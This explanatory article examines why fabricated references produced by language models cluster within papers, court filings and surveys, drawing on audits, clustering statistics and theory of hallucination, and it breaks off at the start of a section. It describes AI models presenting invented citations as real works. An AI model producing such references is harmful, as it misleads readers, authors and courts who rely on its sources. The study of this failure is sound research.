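# Why fabricated references cluster within documents, and what that shows about how language models fail

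## What is a fabricated reference, and what does it mean for fabrications to cluster?

A fabricated reference describes a work that does not exist, usually with a title, a list of authors, a journal or conference, and a year, as in a real reference. Such references are older than AI. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that early studies of citation errors had already found non-existent sources in academic papers. But they have become much more common since large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, came into wide use. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit of biomedical papers in which the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

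Fabricated references also tend to appear several to a document. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models and found thirteen fabrications, eleven of them in two papers. This pattern could have quite different causes, and distinguishing them requires some terms and a little arithmetic.

### How a language model writes a reference

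A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes all the text so far, meaning the user's request and everything the model has already written in reply, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. If $x$ is the request and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is the product of these steps:

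$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The part after the bar matters for clustering because when the model writes the tenth reference in a list, its input includes the nine earlier ones, whether they are real or not. The model can write a correction later, but the procedure has no step that removes an earlier token.

A model writes a reference from memory by predicting likely text, which it learned to do from training data that included many reference lists. It has no catalogue of papers to look things up in. Prediction often gets a famous paper right, because after the first words of the title one continuation is far more likely than any other. For an obscure paper, many continuations are about equally likely, and whichever one the model picks will still look like a surname or a journal. Xu and colleagues describe the result as a combination of tokens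 that go together in a research field, such as well-known authors, prestigious conferences and the usual technical terms.

Language models find some fields of a reference harder to recall than others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models write 108,000 references from memory on 50 topics in computer science, and checked each field against a bibliographic database and, in doubtful cases, the web. In lists of fifteen references, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got the title right in 40% of references, the authors in 13%, and every field in 8%. These models are fairly small and well behind the best of late 2026, so I wouldn't expect a current product to score this low. The ranking of fields may last longer than the figures, since every model did worst on authors.

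A system with a search tool sends a query to a database or the web and adds the results to the text that the model conditions on, so the model can copy a title and its authors instead of reconstructing them. *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 both ways on the magnetic structure of 18 materials. When the model worked from memory, a quarter of the answers whose citations could be looked up had no cited title that led to a paper in the databases. On a score from 0 to 1 for whether the cited papers exist, are eligible and support the claim, the model got 0.43 from memory and 0.81 when given the abstracts from a single search. Older models did far worse without search. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026), GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its research citations, while OpenScholar, a model designed for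 synthesising current research, cited sources as accurately as human experts.

Web search makes fabricated references rarer but doesn't rule them out, and models that can search may still rely on memory. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for the full bibliographic entries. The models got 93% of fields right for highly cited papers and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch interpret the drop as a sign that the models rely on memory even when they can search. That is plausible, but search engines are also slow to index new papers, which would lower the score in the same way. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the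 web addresses cited by ten commercial systems. Depending on the system, 3–13% of the addresses did not load and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, so they probably never existed.

### One fabricated reference, field by field

One of the thirteen fabrications İlter found is titled "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling". No paper has that title, but the REPE method exists. The paper on it is titled "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", with a subtitle about alignment at the representation and prediction levels. The fabricated title is close to a summary of the real one.

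The reference lists the authors as Zhang, Chen and Zhao. The real paper is by Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou. Chen is on both lists, but the surname is so common that the match may be a coincidence.

The reference has the right year but the wrong venue. It lists the main proceedings of EMNLP 2024, a large conference on language technology, but the real paper appeared among the short papers of ACL 2024, another conference in the same field.

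The last part of the reference is its identifier, a DOI. This is a permanent code for a publication, with a prefix for the organisation that registered it and a suffix for the individual work. The DOI in the reference has the correct form and the correct prefix for the venue, but it is not the real paper's DOI. This is roughly what one would expect from a model whose training data contained the prefix thousands of times and the suffix seldom or never. But İlter warns that the references alone cannot show how they were produced, and that an author assembling entries from memory could make some of the same errors.

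### What counts as fabricated

İlter introduced the term chimeric reference for cases like this one, in which a fabricated reference combines parts of real works, for example a real subject with invented authors. Other fabrications have no recognisable original. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, gives an example from a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference: "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", by John Smith and Jane Doe, supposedly from a journal that never printed it. How often each type occurs depends heavily on the sample. Ansari classed 66 of 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS papers as complete inventions. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found 13 complete inventions among 30 fabrications in computing education papers. The other 17 attached false author names to a real title.

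A chimeric reference can contain a working link. In one of Ansari's cases, the identifier opens a real paper with a different title and different authors from those cited. A reader who clicks the link and sees a paper may well not check whether it matches the reference.

A metadata error is something milder, a wrong detail in a reference to a real, identifiable work. A wrong page range or a missing co-author is a metadata error and no fabrication. The border takes judgement, and researchers draw it in different places:

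- The experimental study *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* treats a reference as real if a real publication closely matches both its title and its authors, whatever is wrong with the volume or the DOI.
- Denny and colleagues count a reference as hallucinated only if it contains verifiably false information and repeated searches find no valid record that matches it. A reference that merely leaves out some authors does not qualify.
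- In *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, errors in any two fields are enough. A real paper with the wrong venue and a wrong DOI would count as hallucinated.

One NeurIPS paper cites MuSR, a real paper, with two authors missing, one author added and the wrong conference. Ansari includes this reference among the 100 fabrications, but it seems closer to a metadata error, since any specialist could identify the intended paper. If the whole author list were false, the reference would be chimeric, because no work with that title by those people would exist.

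Large audits cannot examine each reference this closely. Badalova and Mayr compare two such audits. One flags a reference when its identifier leads to a record that does not match and its title is missing from the major databases. The other counts titles with no database match and compares their rate with the rate from before language models. Both rely on titles, so they can miss a chimeric reference with a real title. The second audit also estimates the total number of fabricated references without identifying them, which limits its use for studying clusters.

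Another kind of faulty citation gives the correct details of a real work that does not support the claim. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) warns that correct metadata does not guarantee support. Sun and Peng found that when their model cited real papers from memory, the abstract contradicted the claim in 17% of the cases they could judge, compared with 5% after a single search. These citations may do more harm than invented ones because checking whether the work exists does not expose them. They are a separate problem from fabrication, with its own causes.

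### Measuring clustering

Fabrications cluster when they occur in the same documents more often than they would if the errors were independent. Errors are independent if knowing whether one reference is fabricated does not change the chance that another is.

Independent errors are not spread evenly across documents. Suppose each reference independently has a 10% chance of being fabricated. A list of ten then has no fabrications with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, the figure that *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives for ten items at 90% accuracy. About 39% of lists contain exactly one fabrication, and 26% contain two or more. Two fabrications in one list are therefore weak evidence of clustering. Five or more would be stronger evidence, since chance alone produces that in about one list in 600.

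Suppose ten lists of ten references contain ten fabrications in total. The fabrications could be spread evenly, one per list, or clustered, with five in each of two lists and none in the other eight. The overall rate is 10% either way, so a study that reports only the rate would not show the difference.

One way to measure clustering is relative risk, the chance of an error after an error divided by the chance of an error after a correct item. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, applies it to consecutive factual claims in a model's answers, and the same ratio works for consecutive references in a list. In the case of the two bad lists, if the references within each list are in random order, the reference after a fabrication is one of nine others from the same list. Four of those are fabrications, so the chance of another fabrication is 4/9, or 44.4%. Of the 90 real references,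 80 are in clean lists, where a fabrication never comes next. The other ten are in the bad lists, where five of the nine other references are fabrications. The average chance of a fabrication after a real reference is therefore (10 × 5/9) / 90, or 6.2%. Dividing 44.4 by 6.2 gives a relative risk of 7.2.

Intraclass correlation measures how alike items in the same document are in being real or fabricated. It is usually between 0 and 1, and would be 1 if every list were either wholly real or wholly fabricated. Statisticians have several formulas for it. For lists of equal length, a simple one amounts to subtracting the two chances instead of dividing them, which gives 0.444 − 0.062 = 0.38.

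| How ten fabrications fall among ten lists of ten | Chance after a fabrication | Chance after a real reference | Relative risk | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in every list | 0% | 11.1% | 0 | −0.11 |
| As independent errors would, on average | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Five in each of two lists | 44.4% | 6.2% | 7.2 | 0.38 |

The negative value for one fabrication per list is no mistake. Such a spread is more even than chance would make it.

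Relative risk also depends on the order of references within a list. If the five fabrications in each bad list form a single run in the middle, the relative risk rises to 32. If they alternate with real references, starting from the top, it falls to 0, even though the same two lists hold all ten fabrications. The intraclass correlation does not depend on order, so it stays at 0.38 in both cases.

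### Two explanations for a cluster

Neither number shows why fabrications cluster. One explanation is a shared cause, such as an obscure topic or an author who checks nothing, that raises the risk for every reference in a document. Fabrications can then cluster even if they don't influence one another. The other explanation is dependence between errors, where one fabrication raises the chance of the next, even among documents with the same topic and author. This is possible because a language model writes token by token, so an invented reference becomes part of the input for every later one.

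Real lists tend to combine the two. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on cardiology topics. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 produced ten fabricated references, nine of them on a single topic. That topic was new and broad, and it also called for the longest list, 22 articles. All ten fabrications came after the eleventh reference. The clustering could be due to the topic's novelty, the length of the list, or an early fabrication that led to later ones.

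Finding one fabricated reference is a reason to suspect the others under either explanation. If the fabrications share a cause, the references before the false one are as doubtful as those after it, and deleting it doesn't make the rest more reliable. The model will probably keep inventing references if it keeps writing from memory about the same obscure topic. If one fabrication leads to the next, the later references are more doubtful, and deleting the false one before asking the model for more removes part of the cause. The order of references in a finished paper often doesn't show which one the model wrote first, because many journals sort them alphabetically.

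## Do fabricated references cluster in published documents?

Fabricated references cluster in every audit that reports enough detail to test for it. The strength of the clustering is harder to measure, because auditors miss an unknown share of fabrications and their own errors also tend to cluster.

### Four thousand fabrications in biomedical papers

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the largest count of individually identified fabrications in a letter in *The Lancet*. The count covers the PubMed Central archive. Of the two audits that Badalova and Mayr compare, this one starts from identifiers, specifically those of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team filtered out likely false alarms, searched for the remaining works in PubMed,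 Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted any work found under another identifier as an ordinary error.

The audit covered 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to the medical news service HealthDay. They contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had the necessary identifier. The team found 4,046 fabrications among these, in 2,810 papers. Of those papers, 2,564 had one or two fabrications and 246 had three or more. In a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 checked references were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject, named real urologists as authors and were dated 2023 or 2024.

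Suppose the 4,046 fabrications had fallen on papers at random. They form about 8.2 million pairs, and any given pair would land in the same paper with a probability of 1 in 2,471,758. The expected number of pairs that share a paper is therefore

$$\frac{4046 \times 4045}{2} \times \frac{1}{2{,}471{,}758} \approx 3.3$$

If the fabrications had been spread across papers at random, about 3 would have landed in a paper that already had one. In the actual data, 4,046 fabrications fall in 2,810 papers, which leaves 1,236 beyond the first in each paper, more than 370 times the number expected by chance. With random placement, it would take a literature about 550 times as large to produce a single paper with three or more fabrications, but the team found 246.

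A paper with one fabricated reference is much more likely to contain another than chance would predict. In the same counts, between 37% and 55% of fabrications share a paper with another one, compared with about 0.16% if they were placed at random. The range is wide because the published counts group papers with one fabrication together with papers with two.

### Could uneven papers produce the gap?

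The calculation gives every paper the same chance of containing a fabrication, which is certainly wrong. Fabrications became much more common during the period, and some papers have far longer reference lists than others. Both differences make it more likely that two independent fabrications will appear in the same paper, so the size of their effect matters.

Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports that the rate of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. In the extreme case where all 4,046 fabricated references appeared at the 2026 rate, they would have been spread over about 711,000 papers instead of 2.47 million, and about 12 pairs would have shared a paper by chance.

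The average paper had 39 checked references. As an extreme case for list length, suppose that every checked reference had been in a list of 1,000. There would have been 97,100 lists, and about 84 pairs would have shared one. Even the two extremes together give fewer than 300 pairs, less than a quarter of the 1,236.

Fabrication rates also differ between publishers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one publisher had more than fourteen times the rate of the most selective journals. If every fabrication had come from papers with fourteen times the 2026 rate, chance would account for about 160 shared pairs. Differences between years and publishers are too coarse to explain the clusters, so the cause must differ from one paper to the next or operate within a paper.

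False alarms don't fully explain the gap either. The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be real works. Even if all of these were among the 1,236, about 870 would remain.

Missed fabrications probably make the clustering look weaker than it is. Practical Neurology points out that the team's validation did not estimate how many fabrications the software missed. If the software catches half of all fabrications at random, it will catch both members of a pair a quarter of the time and only one of them half the time, making the pair look like a single fabrication. The 23% of references without a PubMed identifier are a particular worry, because an invented work has no identifier, so a reference to it can include one only by mistake or invention.

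The clusters may also be growing. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026. Dividing fabricated references by affected papers gives an average of roughly 1.1 in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026. False alarms could explain some of the rise in the average. They were probably a larger share of the few cases from 2023, and if they were mostly isolated, they would have pulled that year's average towards 1.

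### Smaller audits, closer reading

Xu and colleagues examined far fewer papers but had people review every reference that their software flagged. Their sample was 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, published from 2020 to 2025, with 2.2 million references. The software flagged 2,530 references whose titles had no close match, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them. More than half were real works, and another 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. Nobody could trace the remaining 603, which appeared in 486 papers. This means that 117 of them were in a paper that already had one, compared with about 3 expected if they were placed at random.

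Language models may not have written all 603 references. One is in a security paper from 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The reference lists no authors and cites a paper called "Heimdallr" in the proceedings of a 2021 conference, but the researchers searched those proceedings and did not find it.

In the same audit, the reviewers also found 136 references that pointed to real works but had seriously wrong details. These appeared in 133 papers, so three were additional errors in a paper that already had one, compared with 0.16 expected by chance. The numbers are tiny, but these errors seem to cluster too. Fifteen papers had both an untraceable reference and a seriously wrong one, when about one would be expected if the two problems were unrelated. A shared cause is the natural explanation for that overlap, since giving the wrong venue for a real paper is quite a different mistake from inventing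 a paper.

Some bad references are scattered across many documents instead of clustering in one. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for AugMix, a real image recognition method, in 16 papers. The error seems to have been copied from one reference list to the next.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports that the scan found hundreds of fabricated references and lists 100 of them, from 53 papers. The company may have favored striking papers when choosing which examples to publish, so these counts could exaggerate the clustering.

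Ansari tallied the list by paper: 49 papers had one or two fabrications, three had between four and six, and one had thirteen. Ansari interprets this as two kinds of author behaviour, occasional use of AI and heavy reliance on it, but four papers with many fabrications are too few to distinguish two groups from a single distribution with a long tail. The list is strongly clustered even without those four. The other 49 papers must contain between 69 and 75 fabrications, so at least 20 of them have exactly two. Scattering 100 fabrications at random over 4,841 papers would produce only about one paper with two.

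The paper with thirteen fabricated references is about measuring the uncertainty of language models. Several of its fabrications share odd errors. Three have preprint identifiers with the letter X in place of the last four digits. Those three and a fourth list a single author followed by the ungrammatical "and et al." In another paper on the list, two references are by "Firstname Lastname and Others". Quirks like these suggest that the fabrications in a cluster have a common origin, perhaps one conversation with a chatbot or one badly filled reference file, rather than being unrelated mistakes an author picked up over months of work.

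İlter also found surveys about language models in which the fabricated references resembled each other. The two worst surveys had seven and four fabrications, and two others had one each. In the survey with seven, the same two invented co-authors appear on more than one entry, and another entry lists its author as "The AI Guy". The survey with four fabrications credits two real systems to pairs of generic names such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa".

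Surveys have very long reference lists, but length alone is unlikely to explain the seven fabrications in one of them. That survey has 336 references. At the overall rate of 13 in 9,012, a list that long would contain 0.48 fabrications on average, and the chance of seven or more is below one in a million. The survey with four fabrications has 194 references, while one with 315 has a single fabrication. Of the two surveys with the most fabrications, one also has the most metadata errors, six of the 41 in the corpus, and the other has the most references that only partly match a real record.

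Denny and colleagues searched 5,225 computing education papers published since 2021 and confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. One paper at a British and Irish conference had seven. At the 2026 SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a large American conference, seven of about 300 papers contained 17 fabricated references, 13 of them in four full papers. The search probably undercounted the fabrications in each cluster. Among references that didn't match a record in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, the researchers checked only those that seemed to cite a computing education venue. A paper could therefore contain many more fabricated references, to psychology journals for example, that the search missed.

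| Corpus | Papers | Fabricated references | Papers affected | Beyond the first in a paper | Expected from random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 2,471,758 | 4,046 | 2,810 | 1,236 | 3.3 |
| AI and security conferences | 56,381 | 603 | 486 | 117 | 3.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025, published list only | 4,841 | 100 | 53 | 47 | 1.0 |
| SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | about 300 | 17 | 7 | 10 | 0.4 |
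| Surveys about language models | 50 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 1.5 |

The last column is calculated as if every paper in a corpus were equally likely to receive a fabrication. The ratio between the last two columns can't be compared across rows, because it shrinks as fabrications become more common, even if the clusters stay the same size. The number of fabrications per affected paper is a little easier to compare. It ranges from 1.2 at the AI and security conferences to 3.3 in the surveys, though the highest values come from the smallest samples.

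The results of another audit, *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), could be mistaken for evidence of clustering. The audit checked accepted papers from three AI conferences and one security conference, counting references to works that do not exist and references with a substantially wrong author list. In 2025, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security had at least two such references. Usually, just under 1% of all references, or fewer, were faulty. If 0.9% of references were faulty and each paper had 40 references, independent errors alone would produce two or more faulty references in about one paper in twenty.

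Russinovich and colleagues also found papers with five or more faulty references, which are better evidence of clustering. Under the same assumptions, independent errors would produce about one such paper in 33,000, and NeurIPS accepted only 5,290 papers in 2025.

Their result also implies that the GPTZero list is far from complete. One in twenty NeurIPS papers would be about 260 papers with two or more faulty references, whereas GPTZero listed 53 with one or more. Part of the difference may be because their result counts references with wrong author lists as faulty.

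### Court filings

Lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted many court documents with invented precedents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 such cases in the US by the start of June 2026, about 60% of them involving people without a lawyer. The figure comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. The database often records how many invented precedents a filing contained.

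The counts vary widely. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated cases for Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 lawsuit in New York in which a lawyer used ChatGPT. It lists three for Riverchase v. Goldwyn, two for Martin v. Hawaii and one for Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton. Some counts are too low. The entry for Mendez v. City of Topeka lists one fabricated case, but Charlotin's checking software found at least two hallucinations in the brief.

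Few of these records give the total number of citations, so a count of ten fabrications, for example, is hard to interpret. Cronkite News (2025) describes an exception, a brief in an Arizona social security appeal. The judge found that 12 of the 19 cases it cited were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". At least three did not exist. It is unclear from the wording how many of the other nine were real cases that the lawyer had misused.

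A more basic limitation is that the database contains only filings that someone caught. It has no clean filings for comparison, so nobody can calculate how much clustering chance would produce. Filings with more fabrications are also more likely to be caught. Suppose an opposing lawyer has an independent 20% chance of looking up each cited case. A brief with one fabrication then has a 20% chance of discovery, and a brief with ten has an 89% chance. The database will therefore overrepresent filings with many fabrications, even if it records every case that courts have noticed.

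The same bias affects the papers that make the news. Retraction Watch mentions a World Bank paper on obesity with at least 14 fabricated references, and an article on bowel surgery in which a librarian found that 12 of 14 references did not exist. These cases show how many fabricated references a single document can contain, but they can't be used to estimate how often such clusters occur.

### How contamination can be diffuse and clustered

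Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. They measured how far the rate of unmatched titles exceeded the rate from before language models, and attributed the excess to hallucination. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which mostly hosts social science and law.

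Zhao and colleagues then asked whether a small number of heavily contaminated manuscripts could be responsible. They sorted papers by the share of their references that had no match. On arXiv, the proportion of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. On SSRN, the difference was proportionally smaller, with increases of 7.4 and 2.0 points. They conclude that the contamination is diffuse and that the data refute a "few bad apples" account.

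This is a convincing answer to their question, and the biomedical audit supports it, since 91% of its affected papers had only one or two fabrications. An editor who looked only for papers full of invented references would miss most of the affected ones.

Rejecting an all-or-nothing pattern doesn't rule out clustering, which is a much weaker claim. If errors in the biomedical corpus were independent, nearly every affected paper would have exactly one fabrication. A second in the same paper would be rare, and a third almost impossible. Most of the 2,810 affected papers have few fabrications, but this is consistent with clustering, which compares them with the other 99.9% of papers, which have none.

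Sorting papers by percentage also hides clusters in long lists. İlter's two worst surveys by count have seven fabrications among 336 references and four among 194. Both shares are about 2%, which would put the surveys in the lowest band that Zhao and colleagues use. The survey with one fabrication among 25 references has a share of 4%, the highest of the four.

The data of Zhao and colleagues also show signs of clustering. In PubMed Central, the excess of unmatched references was 0.27%, or about 0.14 per paper, given an average list of 51 references. If these had been scattered independently, about 13% of papers would have received at least one, and nearly all of those papers would have been in the band with up to 10% of references unmatched. That band grew by 1.4 percentage points, about a ninth as much. The comparison is rough because a paper that already had an unmatched reference does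 not enter the band by gaining another, and because 0.27% is the rate at the very end of the period. But both effects would have to be large to explain a ninefold difference.

Published papers are also a filtered sample. Among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, 2.2% of references were hallucinated by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate among accepted ones. Authors presumably delete some fabrications before submitting. Documents in which most references are invented may therefore be more common among drafts than in any archive, and fabrications may cluster more in a language model's raw output than in the papers people make from it.

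### Clusters that come from the audit itself

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in the same 50 surveys could not be traced to any existing work. İlter withdrew the figure in November, and others who count fabrications per document could make the same mistake.

The first version of the software read the references from PDF files, and extracting text from a PDF often loses the spaces between words. When the space after a DOI disappeared, the software read the DOI and the web address after it as one long identifier, which did not resolve. This happened in 116 of the 154 references that the first version classed as broken links. Another 33 had identifiers that the extraction had cut short. The first version counted 939 phantom citations, none of which was among the thirteen real fabrications. The later audit traced 731 of the 939 to entries in the authors' source files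 and automatically confirmed 652 of those as correct references to real works. The remaining 208 matched no reference and seem to have been scraps of tables, captions and broken lines.

Errors like these cluster because a reference list normally has one style and layout throughout. If the style prints a web address directly after the DOI, and the extraction drops the space in one entry, it will probably drop it in many others. A survey made with a different template may be extracted without errors. In İlter's first version, the software extracted no references from 16 of the 50 surveys, and so found no phantoms there, while the other 34 averaged 28 phantoms each. Nine of the thirteen real fabrications were in those 16 surveys. A relative risk or an intraclass correlation calculated from the phantoms would measure how layout varies between documents, and could easily be high.

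Gaps in databases can have the same effect. A paper on regional law or local history may cite dozens of real works that no major index covers, so an automated check would report dozens of failures in one document. Faulty records also cause false failures. Denny and colleagues examined 828 suspicious references by hand, and in the largest group, 229, the printed reference was correct but the ACM's copy of it was damaged or incomplete.

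This problem affects some audits more than others. People confirmed each fabrication in the audits by Xu and colleagues and by Denny and colleagues, and in the second version of İlter's. People also verified GPTZero's list. Topaz and colleagues worked from structured text, which avoids the lost spaces, but they relied on AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that their letter gives too few details of the method.

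Extraction and matching errors are most likely to affect the results of Zhao and colleagues, who extracted the references of about 39% of arXiv submissions from PDFs and did not confirm unmatched references one by one. Subtracting the earlier baseline removes errors that stayed constant over the years, but not errors that became more common. This matters especially for the small rise in papers with at least half their references unmatched, because a badly parsed reference list would produce the same pattern.

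A reader can usually tell from the entries whether a cluster comes from bad parsing or fabrication. Bad parsing can cut a title in half or run two identifiers together, but it doesn't put the same invented co-authors on two different papers or attribute 18 non-existent studies of one surgical technique to real urologists.

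## Why does a model invent a reference instead of leaving it out?

A model that cannot recall a suitable paper can end the list early, leave a field blank or write that it has no reference to give. Researchers have three main explanations for why models so often fabricate a reference instead: the model may never have learned the reference, it may not detect that it hasn't learned it, or its training may have rewarded guessing. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about an answer that contains several references.

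### How often the model has seen the work

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, then looked up all 100 on Google Scholar. Fifteen references were correct in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but contained at least one error, and 17 matched nothing. Some of the 68 are chimeric references rather than metadata errors. One has the title of a real paper on self-supervised learning but lists five people who didn't write it. The prompt allowed the model to leave a field empty if unsure, but it required five papers and no commentary, so the model could not list only three without breaking the instructions.

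Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper's details appeared in the training data. Among references to real papers, the similarity between the generated entry and the true one rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). Each tenfold increase in citations added about 0.2 to a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The midpoint between guesswork and recall on a fitted curve was about 90 citations. Above about 1,250 citations, the model reproduced entries almost word for word.

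The model's titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while its co-authors and journals stayed mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi's explanation is that blog posts and lecture notes mention titles and first authors, whereas the other details seldom appear outside reference lists. The model seems to pick a year when the topic was active.

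These results are better evidence about wrong details than about invention. A paper that doesn't exist has no citation count, so the correlation leaves out invented references. Niimi also compared references above and below the median of 818 citations. On a scale where 2 means fully correct, the upper group averaged 1.25 and the lower group 0.73. But the 17 invented references presumably all fell into the lower group, because nobody has cited them. Without them, the lower group's average would be about 1.09, and most of the gap would disappear.

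The dates on fabricated references are another sign of missing knowledge. Xu and colleagues tested thirteen models and found that the share of fabricated references rose from 27.61% among those dated 2000 to 98.75% among those dated 2025. Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, and the newest appeared after the models' training data ended. However, the models wrote these dates themselves, so part of the rise could come from a tendency to put recent dates on invented papers, which would fit Niimi's finding about years.

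Rao and Callison-Burch avoided this problem by starting from real papers. Even with web search, their models got only 82% of fields right for papers from 2015 to 2025 with few or no citations. That score is between those for highly cited papers and the newest papers, so obscurity and recency both seem to matter.

### From a gap in memory to a plausible title

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer an account of what happens when a model's knowledge runs out. They measure how strongly a fragment $s$ of the input is associated with a fragment $o$ of the output:

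$$\Psi(o,s) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)}$$

The association between $s$ and $o$ is strong if the fragment $o$ is much more likely when $s$ is present. A hallucination occurs when the associations with a wrong continuation outweigh those with the right one. Sometimes the wrong association is so strong that the model makes the same error nearly every time. If all the associations are weak, the continuation depends on the random draw. The examples concern singers and other facts, but the idea extends easily to references.

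One of Niimi's examples shows how this might work in a title. When asked for papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by their purchases, GPT-4.1 produced a title that began "RFM and CLV: Using", as does the title of a real 2005 paper. The real title continues with "Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis", but the model wrote "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", which would fit many marketing papers. It then added authors and a journal that exist but have nothing to do with the 2005 paper.

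A model can also get references to famous papers wrong. The model credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". They wrote two highly cited papers with nearly identical titles, in 2014 and 2020, and neither has that subtitle. Niimi suggests that the model merged several similar records. If so, frequent exposure to works that resemble each other can itself cause errors.

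### Does good prediction force a model to hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that some hallucination follows from predicting text well. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule can supply, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. The argument has four steps:

1. Some facts in future text will be absent from the training data. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, puts their share at roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once.
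2. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match the frequencies in real text. It must therefore give about that much probability to statements it has never seen.
3. Nothing in the training data shows which unseen statements are true.
4. Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to false ones.

With $n$ training documents that each contain at most one fact, the result is

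$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}$$

If half of all lunch reports appear only once in the training corpus, a calibrated model should get about half of its own lunch reports wrong. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this form of the result needs an extra assumption about how evenly probability spreads over the unseen facts. Without it, the bound no longer constrains the error rate once the corpus is large enough.

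Kalai and Vempala say the argument probably doesn't apply to references. Authors list their papers on CVs and institutional pages, and several indexes copy the details, so nearly every paper should appear more than once, except perhaps brand new ones. Statistics alone therefore don't force a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, because a model's parameters must store a great deal besides article titles.

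Niimi's results fit that suggestion. A paper with 90 citations appears in about 90 reference lists, many of them presumably in the training data, yet it is only at the midpoint of the curve. GPT-4.1 evidently needs to see a reference many times to learn it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalises the proof by comparing writing with classifying. Suppose valid statements and random errors are mixed in equal parts, and each is labelled valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Apart from some correction terms, the share of errors in the model's own writing is at least twice the share of statements labelled wrongly. If the model's probabilities don't separate real references well from plausible inventions, it will also write inventions.

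But this applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could avoid hallucination by answering from a fixed database and otherwise writing "I don't know". Developers train base models further before releasing them as chatbots, and could in principle teach them to admit when they don't know something. Missing knowledge explains why a reference written from memory would be wrong, but a chatbot could still leave it out.

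### Failing to recognise an unknown work

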